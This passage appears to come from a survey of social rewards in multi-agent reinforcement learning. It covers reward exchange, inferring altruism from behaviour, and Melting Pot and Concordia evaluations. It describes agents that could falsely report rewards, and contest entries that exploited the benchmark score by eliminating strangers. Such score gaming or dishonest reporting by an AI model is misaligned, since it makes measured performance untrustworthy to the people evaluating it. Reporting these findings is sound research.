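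In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the cooperator transfers 0 − 5 = −5 to it, so the defector's reward becomes 0 and the cooperator's becomes 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. This remains true if the lone defector's payoff rises to 5.5, a change that broke cooperation under a fixed benevolent weight of 0.7.

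This swap applies fully only to an agent that defects repeatedly. After a long run of cooperation, the partner's average is still about 3, so the partner replies to a single defection with about −2. The defector is left with about 3, roughly what it would have got by cooperating.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with 12. They ran each method 20 times under four schedules that changed the rewards during training:

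| Change in rewards | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Steady growth | Up to 5 times the original |
| Decay | Down to about 2% of the original |
| Steps | From 10 to about 13 times the original |
| Shrinking waves | Repeatedly down to almost zero and back |

With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coins and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. When rewards changed, DRIVE cooperated about as well as before under the first three schedules. When rewards moved in waves, its cooperation dipped whenever they neared zero, then recovered. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some other cases did worse than selfish learning. LIO maintained its performance in four-agent Coins but deteriorated in the other games, even though it learns its payments. Inequity aversion never beat selfish learning in Coins.

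This is good evidence that DRIVE can handle changes in the scale of rewards. However, the older methods in the comparison kept payments or weights suited to the original scale. A harder test would rescale the rewards to a constant size before those methods used them.

The schedules also changed every agent's rewards in the same way, so they didn't test agents whose rewards are in different units. Suppose the second agent's payoffs in the example are doubled, and both agents cooperate and exchange rewards. They get 3 and 6, so the replies are 3 and −3 instead of zero. DRIVE turns their rewards into 9 and 0, as if the second agent had exploited the first.

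DRIVE also relies on honest reports. If both agents cooperate and earn 3 each, an agent that falsely reports an average of 0 raises its own adjusted reward to 6 and lowers its partner's to 0. A lone defector can keep its reward of 5 by never sending that reward to its partner. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. They argue that withholding messages brings no stable advantage, because the agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange.

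### Help that nobody observes

All these methods need some sign that an agent has helped. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied what happens without one. In their 2026 experiments, two agents each had a locked door but shared a single key. An agent got a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both got another 1 if they opened both doors. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key had to drop it for the other. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it, and an agent that found the key couldn't tell whether anyone had left it there.

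Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, and agents trained with each of them opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Plain policy-gradient agents did better when told their own last action, which let them connect the shared reward with having dropped the key. Three algorithms more elaborate than plain policy gradient still failed with this information.

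The successful agents' results varied a lot during training. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction to each agent's policy update, based on how the agent's own policy affects the shared reward. The correction worked more reliably than LOLA, a method that accounts for the other agent's learning, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared.

These agents lost nothing by giving up the key once they had used it, and both gained if the other opened its door. There was no social dilemma and no payment, so the experiment shows only that hidden help is hard to learn even when everyone's interests align. Payments would face an additional problem, since an incentive function can't single out an action that the payer can't observe. This could make restraint hard to reward in Harvest, where an agent that finds an apple may not know that another agent left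 it to help the patch regrow.

### What the designer still has to choose

Payments are useful because they can respond to things a fixed preference ignores. LIO agents learned which partner to pay and for what, and DRIVE maintained cooperation as rewards grew fivefold. Selfish agents may also keep using payments. Kolumbus and colleagues found that players who don't pay can often gain by starting to pay, so designers may have their own reasons to adopt payments.

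But a designer also has to choose the payment rule. Yang and colleagues set the maximum payment at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so that it could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. To choose these numbers, they needed a rough estimate of that loss in each game, which a designer also needs to set a benevolent weight. They also had to choose $\alpha$. DRIVE has no such numbers to tune, but its designer has to decide whose rewards are comparable and ensure that agents report them honestly.

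Payments therefore solve more of the problem within a group of agents that all follow the same rule than between agents from different designers. A designer can give a single agent a fixed preference without anyone's permission, but a payment has no effect unless the recipient's designer counts it towards the recipient's reward. A designer who cares only about apples has no reason to do that. Paying in money, or something else the recipient's designer values, would provide a reason. It would also make the payer bear the cost, which would rule out the free bribes in the Harvest example but not cheap bribes to agents that haven't yet learned what their apples are worth.

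## Inferring social rewards from behaviour

Suppose a cook in a shared kitchen often stands in front of the pot, which keeps a colleague who wants to cook from reaching it. The cook may want the colleague to fail, or may like standing there. Both explanations fit, but they predict different behaviour with a new colleague who only collects finished soup from the counter. A hostile cook would block the counter, while a cook who likes the spot would stay by the pot.

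An agent built to help this cook needs the right explanation, and so does a designer who wants to learn a social reward from people instead of inventing one. The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes recordings of behaviour, called demonstrations, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and finds a policy that earns it.

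Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. A reward is identifiable if observing behaviour for long enough would determine it.

Many methods narrow the possibilities by assuming that people choose better actions more often, but not every time:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

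Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward the person expects from action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. With $\beta = 1$, someone who picks one of two actions 73% of the time must expect its long-run reward to be about 1 higher than the other's. But doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows how to recover both the rewards and the players' consistency in zero-sum games, but only if the overall scale of the rewards is known in advance. The demonstrators don't have to be very good at getting what they want. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) accurately estimated the preferences of agents that pursued them imperfectly.

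### Rewards that survive changed surroundings

Potential-based shaping is one source of ambiguity, since it changes the reward without changing the best policy. This does no harm while the surroundings stay the same, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explained in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how it can cause failures when they change. Suppose an agent always turns left at a junction on its way to a goal. Either a reward for reaching the goal or a reward for turning left would explain this. If a wall then blocks the left passage, an agent trained on the first reward finds another route, while an agent trained on the second keeps turning left.

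In symbols, a method that attaches rewards to actions may recover

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s),$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ led to during the demonstrations. Once the action leads somewhere else, the added terms no longer cancel and can change which policy is best.

Fu and his co-authors separated the reward from shaping by making the learned reward depend only on the state. Their method trains a network to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and trains the agent to make the two hard to distinguish. The network scores each step with $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, so that $h$ can absorb the shaping and $g$ can be kept as the reward. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, a state-only reward that explains the behaviour equals the true one up to a constant.

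They tested this in a maze where the demonstrations went round a wall on the left and the test required going round on the right. Only agents trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In another test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled its two front legs. New agents trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl on the hind legs. These agents scored 130, compared with −59 for a copied policy and 316 for agents trained on the true reward, which shows partial learner transfer.

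Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when the task also depends on actions. In an imitation task with another simulated runner, where nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

For an agent in a group, the other agents are part of the environment. A new colleague changes the effects of a cook's actions, much as moving a wall does. A reward inferred from the cook's behaviour with one colleague may therefore fail with another, even in the same kitchen.

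### What one group leaves open

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that a single equilibrium can reveal little about the players' rewards. Suppose two players in a Stag Hunt always hunt stag together. This shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, so each player's payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything.

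In one of their examples, each player gets 2 if both hunt stag, −1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An agent trained on these payoffs would hunt stag even with a partner that always hunts hare. In another example, a player that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag also gets 2, the partner gets −1, and both get −10 if both hunt hare. One player exploiting the other is an equilibrium under these payoffs, but not in the real Stag Hunt.

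Players who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi considered a Stag Hunt that pays each player 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing otherwise. The players differ in consistency and hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. An observer who knows how consistent each player is, and that the payoffs are symmetric, can work out that when the other player hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare, and when the other player hunts hare, it is worth about 1 less. This rules out both false games, although the four payoffs remain unknown.

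In general, an observer can recover only the average reward of each action, weighted by how often the other players made each of their own choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studied what this means for someone who has to act on the inferred reward, such as a ranger trying to stop a poacher. Suppose the ranger divides patrols equally between two sites, and the poacher visits both equally often. Each site might be worth 2 to the poacher whether or not it is guarded, or it might be worth 4 unguarded and 0 guarded, which also averages 2. If the ranger moves every patrol to the first site, the poacher's visits will stay the same if guarding doesn't affect a site's value, but shift to the second site if it does. The ranger can't find out which to expect by watching the poacher for longer under equal patrols.

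Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games this problem arises whatever fixed policy the ranger uses. In those games, no method that learns from one fixed policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the ranger's loss falls below a certain amount. They instead have the ranger try different policies, chosen to be informative. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which behaviour determines the reward in competitive Markov games. When those conditions don't hold, its method keeps every reward that fits the behaviour.

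### Separating preferences from altruism

Someone observing a kitchen may be unable to tell the cooks how to behave, but may see them work with different colleagues. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to separate what agents want for themselves from how they feel about others. In their model, agent $i$ in a group $g$ of $n$ agents maximises

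$$R_{g,i} = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own preference and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level, which multiplies the average of the others' preferences. A selfish agent has $\lambda_i = 0$. An agent with $\lambda_i = 1$ cares as much about the others' average as about itself, and one with a negative level wants others to do badly. If everyone's level is −1, the game is zero-sum, and if everyone's level is $n-1$, they all maximise the group's total.

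A simplified version of the kitchen shows why a second colleague helps. Let $p$ be how much more the cook likes standing at the pot than at the counter. The first colleague loses 1 if the cook blocks the pot, and the second loses 1 if the cook blocks the counter. With the first colleague, standing at the pot is worth $p - \lambda$ more to the cook than standing at the counter, and with the second it is worth $p + \lambda$ more.

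Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the cook stands at the pot 73% of the time with the first colleague, so $p - \lambda$ is about 1. Many combinations fit this, including $p = 1$ with $\lambda = 0$ and $p = 0$ with $\lambda = -1$. If the cook also stands at the pot 73% of the time with the second colleague, $p + \lambda$ is about 1 too, so the cook likes the spot and is indifferent to colleagues. If the figure drops to 27%, $p + \lambda$ is about −1, so the cook has no preference for the spot and is hostile to colleagues.

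### Why two groups are enough

The example assumes that the observer already knows what the colleagues want. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a result for the harder case, where everyone's preferences and altruism levels are unknown. They assume that each group plays a quantal response equilibrium. This means that each agent follows the formula for imperfect choice given earlier, with values that correctly account for how the others behave. Its policy then satisfies

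$$\frac{\log \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\beta} = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s') \mid s,a\big] - V_i(s),$$

where $\bar r_k(s)$ is the average reward that agent $k$ gets from its own preferences in state $s$, and $V_i$ is the return agent $i$ expects from a state. If $\beta$ is known, the observer can calculate the left side from behaviour. Everything on the right except $\gamma$ and the probabilities of the next state is unknown.

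With one group, the observer can't determine even a selfish agent's preferences, because adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s') \mid s,a] - \phi(s)$ to $r_i$ and subtracting $\phi$ from $V_i$ leaves the equation true for any function $\phi$. The same ambiguity remains with altruistic or hostile agents, even if the observer knows every agent's altruism level.

The expected value of $\phi(s')$ depends on what the other agents do. In a second group, where the others behave differently, explaining the agent's behaviour would generally require a different change to $r_i$. Since the agent has the same preferences in both groups, observing it in both rules out most of the false explanations.

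The two groups have to be different enough for this to work, because a second colleague who behaves exactly like the first adds no information. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ and the others follow their policies. For each action, the observer puts the matrices $I - \gamma T_a$ for the two groups side by side, then stacks the results for all actions. The stacked matrix has two columns for each state, and its rank must be one less than the number of columns. This determines $V_i$ up to a constant.

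If there are $n+1$ agents and each appears in two sufficiently different groups, then by the theorem, behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every preference up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, because if each group leaves out a different agent, every agent still appears in at least two. With three cooks working in pairs, this means observing every pair.

To see why the altruism level is also determined, suppose a cook's true level is −0.5 and the observer guesses −1. The observer could still explain the cook's behaviour by halving its estimate of the colleagues' preferences. But colleagues who cared half as much about soup would pursue it less consistently than the observed colleagues do. The observer could instead adjust its estimate of the cook's preferences, but the adjustment needed would differ from one group to another. Changing $V_i$ can't help either, because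 it can offset only a constant.

The proof rules out these three adjustments individually but doesn't establish its conclusion that no combination of them would work, so a combination may work in some special games. The analysis also assumes that all agents share the same known $\beta$. Not knowing $\beta$ doesn't by itself distort the inferred altruism, because doubling everyone's preferences and halving $\beta$ changes neither behaviour nor $\lambda$.

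### Results in random games

Real recordings are limited, so Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated a range of plausible rewards instead of solving the equations exactly. Their main method first estimates each group's policies from the recordings. It then checks each candidate set of preferences and altruism levels by calculating

$$\Delta(\pi) = \max_i \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

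where $\sigma_i$ is how agent $i$ would respond to the others if the candidate were correct. The gap is zero if the group is in equilibrium under the candidate, and a candidate with a small gap is more plausible. Agents can therefore be somewhat out of equilibrium. A second method calculates the full equilibrium for every candidate, which took about 16 times as long.

They generated random games with three players, 512 states and five actions, and drew the players from a pool of four agents with altruism levels between −5 and 5. They compared their methods with MAMQL and MA-AIRL. MAMQL, from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), learns the value of each agent's actions averaged over what the others do. MA-AIRL is a multi-agent method that, like Fu and his co-authors' method, trains a network to distinguish demonstrations from the agents' behaviour. The table shows the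 error in the estimated altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Full equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Every method had the same total number of demonstrations, but the other methods saw only one group, so much of the difference between 0.024 and 0.855 comes from the data. When the main method also saw only one group, it still did better than MAMQL (0.352 against 0.855), even though MAMQL was given the true $\beta$ and the main method had to estimate it.

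The full-equilibrium method did surprisingly well with a single group. It didn't rely on the recordings alone, since both new methods start from assumptions about which preferences are likely. When Villin and Dimitrakakis weakened these assumptions by making almost all preferences equally likely in advance, the estimates became no better than guessing, even with several groups. The full-equilibrium method was also less reliable in games with four players, where more demonstrations made it worse, probably because equilibria became harder to fit.

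In the four-player games, observing five groups instead of one made the estimates much better. The drawback of adding more groups was that each provided fewer demonstrations, since the total number was fixed.

### Building a kind partner from unkind cooks

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested whether the inferred preferences could produce helpful behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. They simulated a kitchen where three cooks worked in pairs. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver soup, and one wanted both. All were selfish or mildly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the cooks' preferences, they replaced one cook in a pair with an AI agent that maximised

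$$\hat r_1 + \lambda^{\text{target}}\,\hat r_2,$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the inferred preference of the cook it replaced, $\hat r_2$ is that of the remaining cook, and $\lambda^{\text{target}}$ is whatever altruism level the designer chooses. The remaining cook now acted selfishly on its true preferences.

When the agent inferred preferences from all three pairs, raising the target level helped the remaining cook almost as much as it would have if the agent had known the true preferences. The error in the cook's return, averaged over all target levels, was 0.025. It was 0.330 when the same method used only one pair, 0.450 with MAMQL, and 0.548 when the agent copied the replaced cook's policy.

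With MAMQL, raising the agent's target altruism level didn't help the remaining cook and sometimes made it worse off. The problem was MAMQL's inferred preferences, which had an error of 0.330, compared with 0.016 for the main method using three pairs. Misjudging how hostile the cooks were could not have caused this, because the designer sets the agent's altruism level and the agent never uses the inferred one.

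Suppose a mildly hostile cook sometimes blocks the pot to annoy a colleague. If an observer mistakes this for a preference for standing there, an agent trained to be kind will help the cook stand by the pot, even if this delays the soup the cook actually wants. Raising the target level makes the agent give up more soup because of the same mistake. A designer who checked only that the agent earned a high social reward would not notice the mistake.

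This is good evidence that separating preferences from altruism matters, but the test conditions were favourable. The demonstrations came from simulated cooks who were in equilibrium and fitted the model exactly, and the kitchen stayed the same. The inferred preferences are a table with one number for each of five actions in each of 3,420 states, so they can't be applied directly to a kitchen with a different layout. The altruism level is a single number that could carry over, but Villin and Dimitrakakis didn't test this.

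### Friends, strangers and mistaken beliefs

The theorem also assumes that agents have the same altruism level whoever they work with, but people often don't. Suppose the cook has no preference for either spot, dislikes the first colleague ($\lambda = -1$) and is indifferent to everyone else ($\lambda = 0$). Standing at the pot is then worth 1 more than standing at the other spot when the cook works with the first colleague, and the two spots are worth the same with the second. An observer who assumes a single altruism level would solve $p - \lambda = 1$ and $p + \lambda = 0$ to get $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = -0.5$, and would wrongly conclude that the cook likes the pot a little and is mildly hostile to everyone.

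This explains both shifts perfectly but predicts the wrong behaviour with a third colleague who wants to use the pot. The observer would expect the cook to block the pot 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Adding more colleagues wouldn't necessarily help, because each brings another unknown altruism level. The observer would learn more from seeing the same pair in a rearranged kitchen, where standing by the pot no longer blocks anyone. If the cook still stood there as often, hostility could not be the reason.

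Altruism can also depend on what has happened before. A cook who helps only colleagues who have helped in the past may look generally altruistic if everyone in the recordings returns favours. An agent trained to copy that apparent altruism would keep helping a newcomer who never helps in return. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest modelling altruism as a function of past events, which would require more varied recordings.

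Another assumption is that agents know one another's preferences. If they didn't, their behaviour would change as they learned about each other, and it would be easy to mistake ignorance for ill will. For example, a cook who keeps handing plates to a colleague who wants onions may be trying to help, but the colleague gains nothing. Agents that use their own rewards to estimate others' would make the same mistake as the cook whenever tastes differ.

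*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to real people in a similar setting, inferring rewards from how Latino and White American participants played an online cooking game. The inferred reward for one feature of the game was higher for the Latino participants, consistent with their sharing more onions per soup. This shows that the method can summarise differences between groups of people. But a higher reward for sharing doesn't show whether people share because they care about the other player, enjoy giving or expect something back.

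### Larger environments

Villin and Dimitrakakis used the largest kitchen that fitted in their graphics processor's memory. Five agents on a grid of 100 squares can have about 10 billion combinations of positions, before counting apples or waste, so a table of preferences for a game like Clean Up is infeasible. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave larger environments, which would need approximations such as neural networks, to future work. They also acknowledge that checking whether two groups are different enough is hard in practice, and suggest using whatever groups are available.

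In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs no simulator and works in environments where positions and movements vary continuously. It represents each agent's reward as a weighted sum of learned features of the state. During training, it compares the action an agent took with other actions it could have taken, and adjusts the weights so that the action taken has a higher estimated long-term reward. They applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and found that leaders and followers had different rewards, and that these rewards depended on both location and the other animal.

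However, Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the true ones. Each agent's reward can depend on the whole state, including where the others are, so it can combine the agent's own preferences with its attitude to others. A reward learned from the cook at the pot could predict more blocking of the same colleague without showing whether the cook was hostile. Adding Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism term and recordings of several groups might separate preferences from attitudes, but their theorem covers exact equilibria in finite games, and learned features would introduce errors.

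## Tests with unfamiliar tasks and partners

An agent trained on a perfectly inferred reward could still work well only with the partners it trained with. To test for this, a researcher has to change the partners or the game. The conclusions they can draw about the reward depend on what they keep the same.

### Freezing the policy or freezing the reward

A researcher can test an agent's policy by stopping its learning and placing it among partners it has never met. The researcher can also test the reward by keeping its formula, including the weights, and using it to train new agents in a new game.

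| | New partners | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | Do trained agents cope with strangers? (partner transfer) | Do their skills carry over without more training? |
| Freeze the reward and train new agents | Does the reward still work when they learn alongside agents without it? | Does the reward produce the intended behaviour again? (task transfer) |

A frozen policy often can't run in a new game at all, while a reward formula needs only its inputs to exist there.

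Testing a policy can still reveal something about the reward if the researcher also tests agents that differ only in their reward. Suppose agents with a social reward earn 100 with their training partners and 60 with strangers, while selfish agents earn 40 and 38. The agents with the social reward lose more when their partners change, but they do better with strangers. Without the selfish agents, the researcher couldn't tell whether 60 is a good score with those strangers.

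### Prosocial and selfish agents in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is the main benchmark for partner transfer. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Researchers can train agents in a game for as long as they like. They then freeze the agents' policies and test them in the same game with a "background population" of agents that they did not encounter in training. The score is the average task reward of the agents under test, excluding the background population's rewards.

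The tested agents outnumber the strangers in some scenarios and are outnumbered in others. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. In a third kind of scenario, every player is a copy of the same policy, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a particular job.

Groups with fixed roles can also score badly in other scenarios, because the benchmark draws each tested agent independently from the trained group. Suppose two of five agents have learned to clean the river and the other three only eat. If a test draws three agents, allowing repeats, the chance of drawing no cleaner is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. Without a cleaner, the agents may starve, even if the full group looked well organised in training.

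Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each. They trained selfish agents on their own task reward and prosocial agents on the group's average return. They skipped prosocial training in zero-sum games, since the average would always be zero.

Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall. In Stag Hunt, prosocial agents using two of the algorithms scored about as well as selfish ones during training, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play.

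These experiments also test the reward, because new agents were trained with the same prosocial formula in each game. Comparing training scores with test scores helps show whether the reward or the learned policy failed. In the Chemistry games, where agents carry molecules to keep reactions going, prosocial agents already did badly in training, so the problem was the reward. Some agents may have learned to do little because they received the group's reward anyway. In Stag Hunt, agents learned to cooperate in training, but their policy failed when their partners changed.

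The strangers usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, but the main score did not count this benefit. In the game Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the strangers' average return but made their individual returns slightly less equal, probably because only some strangers found a prosocial agent to exploit.

Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per game and kept its settings the same across games. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest.

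The prosocial formula had not changed since 2021, so its much better results in Stag Hunt must have another explanation. Agapiou and colleagues had changed the training setup, given two of the algorithms a component that rescales rewards, and added scenarios. Any of these changes could have contributed. Conclusions about a reward based on one learning algorithm and one set of unfamiliar partners may therefore not hold for others.

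The scores can also mislead, because a high score can mean that another agent did terribly or that doing nothing useful was a good strategy. Agapiou and colleagues scaled each score so that 0 was the worst agent's result and 1 was the best agent's. In Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of its unfamiliar partners' way.

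### How teams won the Melting Pot contest

The benchmark's score is a proxy for cooperation, and a 2023 contest showed how competitors could exploit it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which used four games: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game about claiming territory. In the final phase, the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios. Eight teams beat the best result from Melting Pot 2.0.

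The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using a learned policy. These rules included ways to tell the team's own agents from strangers and to avoid the strangers' beams. In one video of submitted agents, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. This raised the team's score, because the stranger's loss didn't count.

Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left unfamiliar partners with low returns, especially when the team had written its agents' rules by hand. The contest defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but it ranked teams only by how well their agents achieved their own goals. Designers of a social reward can make the same mistake if they choose its weights based on their own agents' returns.

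Before the final phase, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could revise their agents, which made the test less unfamiliar. Trivedi and colleagues also say the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones too closely. The two highest-ranked teams did very well in some games and badly in others, so their overall scores are poor evidence of general cooperative skill.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined what skills the entries' results reflected. They started from labels that described what each scenario required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry, they then estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each requirement $j$, and a base rate of success $\rho$ for when a requirement was absent. Their model predicts an entry's score in scenario $i$ as

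$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\rho + \delta_{ij}\theta_j\big],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if scenario $i$ has requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one entry has a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5. Its predicted score is $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$ when a scenario has none of the seven requirements, and $0.5 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.37$ when it requires only reciprocity. Another entry has a base rate of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.8, so its predicted scores in the same two scenarios are about 0.48 and 0.43. The first entry would win a contest with equal numbers of both scenarios, even though the second is better at reciprocating.

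The contest results showed a similar pattern. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation didn't help.

This conclusion is plausible but depends on the labels. Some requirements appeared in only a few scenarios, and several always appeared together. Tešić and colleagues kept only requirements that were associated with lower scores, and interpreted abilities only for entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. The estimates are more useful for questioning the ranking than for producing a new one.

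The contest also can't show which rewards transfer, because the teams that designed extra rewards also chose different algorithms, training partners and network designs. One team trained its agents on the sum of everyone's rewards. The agents developed bad habits without competitors, so the team added other players that collected apples. If that team's agents did well with strangers, either the summed reward or the added players could explain it.

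### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later contest that changed the setting as well as the partners. It tested agents built on a language model in situations described in text. The contest used Concordia, a simulator in which each agent writes what it wants to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens and tells the agents what they observe.

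The contest, held in 2024, had five kinds of situation:

- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Friends choose a pub when they prefer different ones and some may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike or keep earning wages.
- Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Teams developed their agents in public versions of these situations. The organisers then tested 25 teams' agents in 14 unseen scenarios, which varied in time, place, number of players and partners. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority of the players and sometimes the minority. The highest-ranked agents then played with one another.

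Every team had to use Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and select the model's input. This made the comparison fairer, since no team could win by paying for a better model.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but was below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Before the contest, Smith and colleagues had labelled the skills each situation required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

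A low score doesn't necessarily show that the agents were uncooperative. They sometimes lost track of the task or wrote irrelevant text, which would lower a score whatever the agent's preferences. Several teams also reported much better results in development than in the final test, which suggests they overfitted to the public scenarios. The results come from one small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what stronger models can do.

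Concordia tests fixed agents with both new partners and new variants of familiar situations. The model was not trained on a social reward during the contest, so Concordia can be used to test agents trained on such a reward, but it doesn't yet provide evidence about the reward itself.

### What theory guarantees when a team changes

A benchmark can only test a sample of possible partners. In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) instead derived limits on how much a team's performance can change when its members change. They describe each agent by a list of capabilities, such as speed or accuracy, and assume that the team's reward and the probabilities of what happens next depend linearly on these capabilities.

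Suppose a new agent replaces agent $i$. If $V$ and $V'$ are the best returns that the old and new teams could achieve, then

$$|V' - V| \leq \frac{(s_{\max} + \gamma d V_{\text{mid}})\,a_i\,\epsilon}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two agents in any capability, $a_i$ is agent $i$'s share of influence over the task, and $d$ is the number of capabilities. The constant $s_{\max}$ limits the reward on a single step, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the highest return the team can expect from any state. Replacing an agent therefore changes less when the substitute has similar capabilities and the agent has less influence over the task.

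The limit can be very loose in long tasks. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, there are two capabilities, $s_{\max}$ is 1, and the highest possible return is 100, so $V_{\text{mid}}$ is 50. If a substitute that differs by 0.01 replaces one of four equally influential agents, the team's best return could change by up to about 25. If the team keeps its old policy instead of learning the best new one, the limit on its loss is about 50. The actual change could be much smaller.

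Mahajan and colleagues also derived limits for adding or removing agents and for misjudging their capabilities. But all these results assume that every agent shares the same reward, so they cover a new partner that is slower but still works for the team, not one that takes the rewards for itself. In a social dilemma, transfer to a new partner can fail because the partner has different aims, even if it has the same capabilities as the old one.

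### When a partner always defects

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that maximises $R_i + 0.7R_j$ puts just enough weight on its partner's reward to make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent a designed reward of $0 + 0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$, while defecting gives $1 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.7$. If the partner always defects, the agent therefore keeps cooperating and gets a task reward of 0 in every round, while the partner gets 5.

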